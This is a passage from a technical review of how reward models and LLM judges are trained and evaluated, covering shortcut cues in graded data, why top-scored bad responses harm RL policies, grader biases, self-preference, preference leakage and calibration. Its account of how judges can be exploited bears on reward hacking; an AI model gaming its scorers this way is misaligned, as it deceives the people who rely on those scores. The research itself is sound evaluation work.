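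After the change, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges still did better than the same model without fine-tuning. They may have learned something about the errors themselves, or they may have found another cue. The word-counting classifier was still right on 91% of the altered logs, relying on common words such as "already" and "now". These words may be part of the mistake, as when an agent claims to have already found an object, or they may be another trace of how the mistake was inserted. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

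A second benchmark in the study, AFTraj, includes both inserted errors and natural ones, which agents made on their own. A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Subject matter may explain part of this difference, because all the coding errors were inserted. Even so, a scorer trained on inserted errors needs to be tested on natural ones.

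These judges learned step labels rather than rubric scores, the large losses come from a single set of logs, and the cue is unusually obvious. Still, holding out tasks gave no protection, because the same procedure had made the errors in both the training and test logs. The same problem arises in rubric training when the responses are written to order.

### Which errors matter for a reward model

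When a scorer is used to train a policy, its errors matter far more on some responses than on others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from the usual reinforcement learning objective, which rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting policy, with a parameter $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of a response with score $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

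Suppose that the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both in score and in true quality, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response with score $u$. The trained policy's average quality is then

$$Q=\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ grows so quickly that low-scoring responses barely count. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy draws 63% of its responses from the tenth with the highest scores and less than 0.01% from the tenth with the lowest. Applying the formula to some simple errors gives the following average quality:

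| Scorer's error | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ranks the worst tenth in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ranks the best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Swaps the best tenth with the worst tenth | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The middle rows illustrate Zhang and colleagues' argument that a scorer has to distinguish excellent responses from good ones. The harm is small when the penalty is strong, and grows as the penalty weakens and the policy is optimised harder for the score.

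The last row qualifies that conclusion, since giving a terrible response a top score does far more damage than mixing up excellent ones. The errors that matter are those among the responses the scorer rates highest, which can be bad. A training set should therefore include bad responses that look good, such as a confident answer that falsely claims to have followed the instructions. The formula is also idealised, since it assumes that responses of equal quality always get the same score and that training reaches the ideal solution.

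Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by improving rubrics rather than training a scorer. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two responses from other models and revised the rubric to capture their differences. In the version with several rounds, each round used the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. A prompted GPT-4.1-mini scored responses against the finished rubric during GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

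In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The table gives results for medical prompts. The win rate is against a stronger Qwen3 model, as judged by GPT-4.1. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, on 1,000 training prompts. The pairs of responses came from either the stronger Qwen3 model or the untrained policy.

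| Responses used to revise the rubric | Win rate (%) | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger pairs (%) | Accuracy, weaker pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 0.300 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 0.291 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5 | 0.316 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 0.335 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four pairs from 16 leading models | 34.4 | 0.351 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

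The improvement depended on the quality of the examples as well as on revision, because a revision based on the weaker Gemini model did not raise the HealthBench score. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may inflate the win rates but does not affect the HealthBench score. The results also suggest that reading responses before writing criteria helps if the responses are strong enough, even when the same rubric is used for every response to a prompt.

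The accuracy figures are less informative. They count ties as wrong, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing, and a rubric with more criteria could score higher just by producing fewer ties. The 16-model rubrics also trained a better policy than the rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, despite being slightly less accurate on the stronger pairs, so accuracy among strong responses cannot fully explain the difference in policy quality.

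A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues used a setup closer to a rubric-trained scorer. They trained reward models on GPT-4.1's overall preferences between medical responses, without a rubric, then trained a policy against each one. When the reward model's training pairs came from the untrained policy, the resulting policy had a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Using pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered these to 22.4% and 0.280. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score nearly unchanged at 0.303.

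Strong examples therefore helped when GPT-4.1 turned them into criteria, but not when they replaced the policy's own responses as training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model picked up superficial features of Gemini's writing that GPT-4.1 also favours. This would fit the combined result, although that reward model also had twice as many training pairs. They note that other teams have trained good reward models on responses from stronger models, but with up to 20 million examples instead of the 5,000 pairs used here.

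### Assembling the training set

Most of the responses used to train a reward model should come from the policy it will score or from similar models, because those are the responses it will have to compare. Strong responses from other sources can supplement these and help whoever writes the rubrics. A scorer that will grade many models needs recent responses from several of them, and the developer should collect more when a new generation of models appears. If older models still matter, keeping some of their responses is a sensible precaution, but the best proportion is unknown.

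The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of responses. The DeepScaleR judges' performance dropped more on unseen questions than on answers from newer models. With a fixed grading budget, grading a few responses to each of many prompts is probably better than grading many responses to each of a few prompts, although Singh and colleagues did not compare the two.

Before training, a developer can look for cues by fitting a small classifier to part of the input, such as the response without its prompt or rubric. If the classifier predicts the scores nearly as well as a full scorer, a model can predict them without grading against the rubric. The classifier may have found real quality, since a response full of spelling mistakes looks poor under most rubrics. A test like the one Xu and Gao ran with the added reasoning can distinguish real quality from other cues.

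Developers can also add changed examples like these to the training set with their original scores. In the agent logs, half the training examples could include reasoning after the error and half could omit it, so that judges could no longer get the answer from where the reasoning ends. Xu and Gao used the changed logs only for testing, so it is unclear whether judges trained this way would learn to find errors or rely on another cue. To catch a cue that nobody suspected, a developer can reserve all responses from one model, and all responses made by one method, for testing.

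## Choosing who gives the scores

The chosen responses still need scores, which may come from a teacher, a panel of annotators or a larger model. A scorer trained on them learns the score-giver's unwritten habits along with the rubric. Suppose a grader who went only by the words of rubric $r$ would give response $y$ the score $g_r(x,y)$. The score in the training set is then

$$t=g_r(x,y)+h_r(x,y)+\varepsilon,$$

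where $h_r$ is the score-giver's habit, such as marking long answers up, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages to zero. Training with squared error pushes the scorer towards the average of $t$, which is $g_r+h_r$. More data from the same score-giver reduces the effect of $\varepsilon$ but leaves the habit in place, and held-out scores from that score-giver contain it too.

### Conventions to keep and errors to remove

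A scorer should copy some of examiners' habits but not others. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that examiners in German law exams may not penalise a candidate again for later reasoning that went wrong only because of an earlier mistake. A rubric that lists only the steps of the solution would omit this rule, and a scorer following it literally would deduct marks at every later step. The scorer should therefore copy the convention from the examiners. But graders also give higher marks for length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and no examining board would want a scorer to copy that.

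A developer can separate the two by adding each suspected habit to the rubric as a line and asking the rubric's owners whether it belongs there. If it does, the line should stay, so that the scorer can learn to apply it only with rubrics that include it.

How strictly to grade is mostly a convention. German law lets each examiner set their own standard, as long as they apply it to every script. On 15 scripts from a mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A reward model trained on the pooled grades of such examiners learns an average standard that possibly none of them holds. In the school essays that Kumar and colleagues used, each essay was scored by only one of seven graders, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a grader was strict or the batch of essays was weak.

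Models also differ in strictness, and each judge in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) favoured certain scores on the scale. Four of the five prompted judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) were more lenient than human experts. A judge can be lenient even when it notices a mistake. In two worked cases in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge identified the student's main error but still gave too many marks.

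Preference for length also depends on who gives the scores. Most of the prompted judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *Cheems* (2025), both GPT-4o and human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the humans tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was large. People may also disagree with each other about length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), three annotators compared responses that differed in length, and the published agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority.

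### A high correlation can hide a changed standard

In this constructed example, a score-giver recognises weak work correctly but is reluctant to give high marks.

| True score | Number of responses | Score given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 |

The true scores have a variance of 1.4275, the given scores have a variance of 0.6875, and their covariance is 0.9375. The correlation is therefore

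$$\frac{0.9375}{\sqrt{1.4275\times 0.6875}}\approx 0.95.$$

Yet only 60 of the 100 scores are right. If a response needs a 4 to pass, 40 should pass and only 15 do.

A uniform shift doesn't change correlation, and neither does a narrower range, because correlation divides by each grader's own spread. Here, only the merging of 3s and 4s lowers it, by making the relationship between the two graders' scores slightly nonlinear. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises the lower average, but at 0.82 it still looks good. The problem shows most clearly in the mean difference of −0.4 levels and a count of how often the score-giver uses each level.

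*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Five prompted judges compared two small models trained to give advice on dental hygiene. The same model's average correctness score ranged from 0.730 to 0.950 across judges, while the two models never differed by more than 0.036 under any one judge. The judges mostly agreed on which model was better, but the same model would have passed or failed a release threshold of 0.8 depending on the judge.

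### Where judges match human raters and where they all miss

A second judge would not reveal a bias that it shares with the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how much two kinds of judge differ. Three of the five judges were prompted models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Jev's training data are undisclosed. The Decider is a Qwen model fine-tuned on about 626,000 labelled examples, which include ratings of individual qualities, so it is the closest of the five to a rubric-trained scorer.

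All five judges used the same criteria to grade 5,003 response-criterion pairs from nine human-graded datasets. The table shows how often each judge's level exactly matched the human label on six of these datasets. The team put each question to both decision models in two ways, so each model has two ranges of results. The last column shows how often a single rater matched the rounded average of the others.

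| Material | Prompted judges (%) | Jev (%) | Decider (%) | Single rater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 14.1–29.8 | 13.4–15.3 | 47.1–51.0 | 51.4 |
| Whole dialogues | 46.7–56.9 | 48.6–51.6 | 37.8–41.1 | 64.9 |
| Replies in personal chats | 57.8–60.6 | 55.0–56.4 | 48.9–57.8 | 72.6 |
| Single dialogue turns | 57.7–60.6 | 56.2–66.7 | 48.0–50.1 | 63.8 |
| Replies in chats about facts | 58.8–65.6 | 62.0–66.2 | 60.6–69.4 | 61.7 |
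| Long answers to questions | 65.0–71.6 | 68.7–69.7 | 69.5–71.7 | 55.4 |

The judges did as well as a single rater on factual chats and better on long answers. However, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the long answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. On a seventh set, HelpSteer2, giving every response the same score was right 60.0% of the time. Only the Decider beat this, with 63.1%, and its training data included HelpSteer2 labels.

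The essays resemble the constructed example. Of the human raters' scores, 36.3% were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the prompted judges. On six of the seven sets with graded levels, Jev and all three prompted judges gave lower scores than the raters on average. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the prompted judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

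Several explanations fit these results. The judges may read the level descriptions too literally, for example by reserving the top grammar score for writing that seems native. The raters may have followed conventions that the descriptions leave out. The judges may also share a reluctance to give top marks, learned from similar training data. All three would make every judge score lower than the raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch did not vary the criteria in a way that would distinguish between them. They suggest giving the same descriptions to untrained human readers. If these readers also scored too low, the descriptions would probably be at fault, and if they matched the raters, the judges would probably share a bias.

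The Decider, however, received the same text and nearly matched a single rater on the essays. It may have learned to use the top of the scale from its training on human ratings, but the study does not explain this result. Part of its remaining error may come from rounding, because nearly half of the essay labels were averages that fell halfway between two levels. On average, one of the Decider's two versions scored 0.46 levels too low when the team rounded these labels up and was almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

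### When the score-giver grades a relative

A model that gives scores can also favour its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 prompted judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. For each judge, the paper divides the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

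Such a high ratio is possible partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes when grading unrelated models. It may also come from repeated errors rather than from GPT-5 favouring its own style, since a model that misread a problem when writing the code will probably misread it again when grading. On IFEval, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were statistically significant. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, though some judges were harsher on their own responses.

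A scorer can inherit this bias through its labels. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as judges, one on GPT-4's verdicts and feedback and the other on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The judge trained on GPT-4's output was more accurate on standard benchmarks, but it also ranked GPT-4's responses too highly, sometimes above better ones. The team then kept only the examples where both teachers chose the same response, so that only the feedback differed. They concluded that labels and written feedback both transmit the bias. Filtering out doubtful verdicts is therefore not enough to remove the bias if the scorer also learns from the teacher's explanations.

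Human labels would not make a scorer entirely neutral. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour responses from the language model they were built on slightly more than other reward models do. Models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu's responses more.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem. If one model writes a policy's training data and a related model judges the policy, the judge may reward features that the policy copied from its teacher. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned two small models on each set of answers. The three large models were then prompted to judge the resulting policies in pairs, so the study did not test fine-tuned scorers.

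The leakage score measures how much better a policy does with its related judge than with the other policy's judge. If each judge preferred its own policy by 62 to 38, the score would be 24%. The table shows averages for policies trained by GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
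| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Training a policy with DPO on the judge's preferences, rather than on its answers, gave a leakage score of only 5.2%. Leakage was also close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so not every pair of models is affected. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove differences in style, and to 9.8% when differences in format were removed. The judges could not reliably recognise responses from their own policies, though a small classifier correctly identified which of three policies had written a response 82.4% of the time.

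The leakage score shows that judges disagree but not which one is wrong, so Li and colleagues used pairs with human labels to find out. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring a related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other. A prompt aimed at the bias did not help (the gap was 18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

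A policy can pick up a judge's trait even when the trait isn't visible in the text being scored. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), policies that wrote only made-up syllables or numbers shifted towards their judge's favourite animal. Kim and Choi did not detect this effect when the judge came from another model family.

These results are a reason to use different model families for writing responses, scoring them and testing the finished scorer. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) took this approach when testing small models that summarise articles, using three judges from three families, none of them the teacher's or the student's. The judges graded each summary against the article without seeing the teacher's version. Grading against that version would have rewarded imitation.

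### Several score-givers

Averaging scores from several graders works well when their errors are independent. Nagl cites a study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. This fits the standard formula, in which the average of $k$ graders, each with reliability $\rho$, has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. The formula gives 0.81 for three such professors.

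But if every score-giver has the same bias $b$ and an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Extra score-givers reduce only the second term. This may be why panels helped so little in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, where the judges' median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's. Panels can still reduce a bias that only some members have. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the panel's stronger judges and less to the mix of families.

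A developer can also train a model to combine the judges' scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten prompted judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The target scores came from a large Llama model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so the experiment does not show how well the method matches real people's preferences.

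A plain average of the judges explained 49.8% of the variance in the target scores. Fitting a straight line raised this to 54.4%, and a small neural network that combined all ten scores reached 57.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from correcting the scale rather than from weighting the judges.

The team then distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too generous or pushing them towards the middle. The variance explained by the plain average fell by up to 40%, while the learned combinations remained fairly stable. But these distortions were relatively easy to correct because they didn't change how each judge ranked the responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either method handles judges who rank responses wrongly.

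Distorted training labels did more damage. The learned combinations still explained more than half of the variance when 30% of the characters gave randomly noisy scores, but less than 40% when half of the characters compressed their scores from 0–10 into 2–8. The comparison is rough because the shares of distorted characters differ, but it agrees with the formula at the start of this section, in which averaging reduces random errors but not habits.

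Another option is to constrain what the scorer can learn from the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model with one weight per rubric item to preferences from Gemma, which judged responses under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight for sycophancy was still positive, so the team required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviour and zero or less for undesirable behaviour, leaving the data to determine only their size. This prevents the scorer from reversing a criterion, but it cannot correct for a habit that no item describes.

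### Worked examples of each level

A rubric can include sample answers for each level as well as descriptions. According to Nagl, rubrics improve agreement among human graders most when they come with sample answers or training. Exam boards also have graders mark the same scripts beforehand, and mix in scripts with known scores to catch anyone whose standard has changed. Developers could do the same with a model that supplies training scores, particularly if an update might change how it scores.

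There is less evidence for models. Rao and Callison-Burch proposed adding sample essays for each level but did not test this. Samples close to a boundary would probably help most. The score-giver in the constructed example needs to see a strong 3 next to a weak 4, because a typical 1 and a typical 5 would not show where 3 ends and 4 begins.

### Realigning the scores to local labels

A developer who cannot change who gives the scores can correct them afterwards, using a small set of responses graded by the people whose standard matters. The simplest correction is monotone, so it can stretch or shift the scale but never reverses the order of two responses.

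In the constructed example, changing every 4 to a 5 raises exact agreement from 60% to 75%, but it cannot separate the 30 true 3s from the 25 true 4s, because all 55 have the same score. Depending on where the developer sets the pass mark, either 15 or 70 responses pass, when 40 should. If the scorer gave fractional scores, with the true 4s above 3.1 and the true 3s below it, a pass mark of 3.1 would separate them. Developers should keep the scorer's probabilities or fractional scores instead of rounding them early.

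Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built realignment into RULERS, a method for prompted judges. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which then remains the same for every response. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples combines the results into a raw score $z$. Finally, RULERS matches the distribution of raw scores to that of the human scores:

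$$\hat y=F_Y^{-1}(F_Z(z)).$$

$F_Z(z)$ is the share of calibration examples with a raw score of at most $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same percentile. If 15% of the human scores were 5s, the top 15% of raw scores in the calibration set become 5s. The last step rounds the score to a valid level.

The team also applied realignment to scores from a simple prompt, to see how much it achieves alone. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

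| Material | Simple prompt | Simple prompt, realigned | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Realignment accounts for about a third of the gain on the essays and just over half on the other two sets. Hong and colleagues credit the rest to the structured checklist and evidence, but the comparison isn't quite equal. RULERS produced several scores to realign instead of the simple prompt's one, so its regression could also learn how much weight the human graders gave each quality. With 100 labels instead of 200, the realigned simple prompt did slightly better than RULERS on summaries (0.374 against 0.339).

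Measuring agreement with kappa also favours predictions whose distribution matches that of the human scores. Suppose the human scores have a variance of 1 and the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with them. The predictions with the lowest squared error cluster near the mean, with a variance of only 0.36. Their squared error is 0.64 and their kappa is 0.53. Stretching them to a variance of 1 raises kappa to 0.60 and squared error to 0.80. Stretching is useful when the number of responses that pass matters, but it moves individual scores further from the human ones on average.

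Realignment with RULERS also requires a new checklist and a new fit for each task, and a scorer that handles thousands of rubrics will not have 100 human labels for each. In those cases, it is more important to choose a good score-giver before training. *SAGE* (2026) describes one way to do this for search results. Its developers first calibrated a large judge against expert decisions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer on the judge's grades. They evaluated the scorer mainly by its agreement with the experts rather than with the judge, so that errors copied from the judge would count against it.

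A monotone correction keeps responses in the same order, so it can't repair a wrong ranking. If a judge who favours length gives a long response a 4 when it deserves a 3, and a short one a 3 when it deserves a 4, the correction will leave at least one of them wrong. The developer then needs a correction that takes length into account, or new training scores. To check whether a scorer has this problem, the developer can compare its scores with local human scores separately for long and short responses, and for related and unrelated models. If a 3 from the scorer corresponds to a human 4 in every group, one correction is enough. If it corresponds to a 4 for short responses and a 2 for long ones, the scorer is ranking some responses wrongly and a single monotone correction won't fix it.

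## Choosing the answer format

After choosing the rubrics, responses and score-giver, a developer has to decide what the scorer should return. For the bicarbonate reply, it could give 3 out of 5, pick the better of this reply and another, or answer yes or no to "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". It could judge the criteria one at a time or all together, with or without writing out its reasoning first. These choices affect accuracy and the amount of compute needed, and a scorer that works well on new rubrics in one format may fail in another.

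### What each format costs

Suppose a developer wants to grade eight responses to the same prompt under ten criteria.

| Format | Requests to the scorer | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| One score on a scale for each response | 8 | Many ties, and a standard that differs from the score-giver's |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | Favouring a position, and no sign of whether either response is good enough |
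| Yes or no, one criterion at a time | 80 | No credit for a half-met criterion |
| Yes or no, all ten criteria at once | 8 | The verdict on one criterion affects the others |

Prompted judges often compare responses more reliably than they score them, partly because scores tie. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) checked two prompted judges against the rewards in a reinforcement learning environment. The stronger judge, Flash, was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores tied on half of the pairs, while its rankings tied on only 2.7%. A scorer that returns probabilities instead of whole numbers would avoid most of these ties.

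Judging each criterion in a separate request costs more than judging them all in one, but the difference is smaller than the number of requests suggests. Suppose the prompt and response total 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), there are ten criteria of 50 tokens each, and the judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning per verdict. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, ten separate requests cost as much as 20,500 read tokens, which is 1.8 times the 11,500 for one joint request. With bare verdicts of five tokens, the ratio rises to 6.1, because most of the cost of separate requests is then for rereading the prompt and response. Long reports are expensive to grade either way. In *Autorubric* (2026), 5,586 separate verdicts on research reports cost $130.06, or about 33 cents each time a judge graded a report. At that rate, grading 100,000 reports in a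 reinforcement learning run would cost about $33,000.

Writing out reasoning takes time, and it can only improve a verdict if the scorer writes it before the verdict. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained judges on GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers. The judges give their scores first so that users can skip the explanation. Skipping it cut the time for 5,000 pairs from 50 minutes to 3. Putting the explanation first barely changed agreement with GPT-4 (75.5%, against 75.9% with scores first), but it reduced the judge's net preference for the first answer in a pair from 13.1 points to 4.5.

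That test used questions similar to the training questions, where reasoning may matter least. In the essay study by Peczuh and colleagues, writing a justification first helped only on held-out rubrics. The format is also hard to change after training. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that JudgeLM still gave its scores first when told to explain first.

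### A judge that failed outside its own format

Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. The first two columns show accuracy on pairs, and the last two show correlation with the scores in Prometheus's own test. That test's "ood" (out-of-distribution) split uses rubrics absent from training.

| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM pairs (%) | PandaLM pairs (%) | Prometheus test | Prometheus "ood" split |
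|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | pairs | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM, 7B | pairs | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J, 13B | pairs and scale | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus, 13B | scale | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Prometheus, grading each response separately | scale | 54.2 | 45.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

Prometheus did no worse on unseen rubrics than on those it was trained on, and it beat GPT-4 on both parts of its own test. But when it had to score both responses in a JudgeLM pair at once, it picked the right verdict (first, second or tie) less often than random guessing would. Its accuracy rose by 30 points when Huang and colleagues had it grade each response separately and then compared the scores. Asking for two scores at once therefore accounted for about half of its 60-point gap to GPT-4.

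The other half has several possible causes. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie. The criteria and the responses also changed. GPT-4 wrote Prometheus's training responses to match a requested score, while JudgeLM's came from ordinary models. The table shows that a good result on unseen rubrics did not carry over to a new setting, but it does not measure the effect of format alone.

Auto-J, which was trained in both formats, was the best of the outside judges in every column and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. It was also larger than the two pairwise judges, so the mixed training may not be the only reason it did better.

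Zhu and colleagues tested a smaller format change in a better-controlled experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 examples, either with or without a reference answer in the prompt, and measured each version's agreement with GPT-4.

| Training examples | Tested without a reference (%) | Tested with a reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None with a reference | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| All with a reference | 75.7 | 80.2 |
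| Mixed | 76.9 | 80.4 |

Adding reference answers made the judge trained without them slightly worse, even though references should make grading easier. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references removed this problem without reducing performance. The judge trained only with references fell from 80.2% to 75.7% when they were removed. Most of that fall probably came from the missing information rather than the change of format, because the judge trained without references scored almost the same, at 75.9%.

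### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted to its training data. Their evidence that the model is task-specific is stronger than their evidence that it is a classifier or that it has overfitted.

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the judges used instructions about a particular quality. When they replaced the general rubric of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus with one about factual accuracy or toxicity, its accuracy fell slightly, by 1.0 to 2.4 points on three tests of factual accuracy and by 4.1 points on toxicity. But its accuracy on the factual tests was 45% to 53% with either prompt, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A judge that cannot recognise factual errors will do badly whether or not it uses the instruction. Auto-J's results were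 similar on these tests, but on pairs about safety the specific prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. The claim that both judges had lost the ability to follow such instructions is therefore too broad.

They then trained new judges on each dataset, including DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models. On Prometheus's data, DeBERTa reached correlations of 0.835 and 0.813, close to the original judge's 0.864 and 0.869. It also came within about a point of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test. On Auto-J's test it scored only 31.7%, against Auto-J's 53.6%, possibly because its input is limited to 512 tokens.

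This result is evidence about the test as well as the judges. If a small classifier can predict the scores under unseen rubrics, either it applies those rubrics well or the scores depend on something simpler. The second explanation seems more likely for responses that GPT-4 wrote to specification.

The third piece of evidence is that the newly trained judges' scores on Prometheus's test correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Good judges would also produce this pattern. In the notation of the previous section, every judge trained on the same scores moves towards $g_r+h_r$, the correct score plus the score-giver's habit. Two judges that learned this perfectly would correlate at 1 with each other, whether or not they read the rubric carefully. GPT-4 never trained on these scores, so it could not have learned the habit from them.

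LLMBar, a set of answer pairs, provides better evidence of a shortcut. In four of its groups, the wrong answer looks better. JudgeLM was right on 62.0% of the ordinary pairs but only 23% to 47% of the misleading ones. GPT-4 also did worse on the misleading pairs, but was still right on 64% to 77% of them.

A classifier can handle more than one task. The Decider, one of the decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, returns only probabilities but accepts new criteria as input. It was significantly less accurate than a prompted judge in 5 of 27 comparisons and more accurate in 8, though its training data overlapped with at least one of the test sets. Narrow training data and a single prompt template are more likely to have caused the failures in 2024 than classification itself.

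### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the cheap judge for cases it is sure about and send the rest to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty by the average entropy of the judge's output,

$$H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when the judge is almost certain of every token. They also subtract the entropy of the same model before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from training. This correction made little difference on average.

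Sending half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing which cases to send accounts for about 3 points of the gain. The results for Auto-J were almost identical. Huang and colleagues did not try the method on Prometheus, the judge with the worst format problem.

Routing cases between a cheap judge and a stronger one saves money, but the combination is rarely much better than the stronger judge alone. Suppose the cheap judge decides 50 of 100 cases and passes the rest to the stronger judge. If those 50 include 4 cases that only the cheap judge gets right and 3 that only the stronger judge would have got right, the combination beats the stronger judge by one point. A large gain requires the two judges to make different mistakes.

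In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, prompted judges repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, and repeated Jev's about as often. Even with the best possible cut-off for each dataset, routing from a decision model to a prompted judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. More expensive fallback models did not raise this maximum gain. Routing did save money, because the prompted judges cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

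Checking a scorer's confidence also won't detect a wrong standard. A scorer that has learned never to give top marks may give each 3 that should have been a 4 with full confidence.

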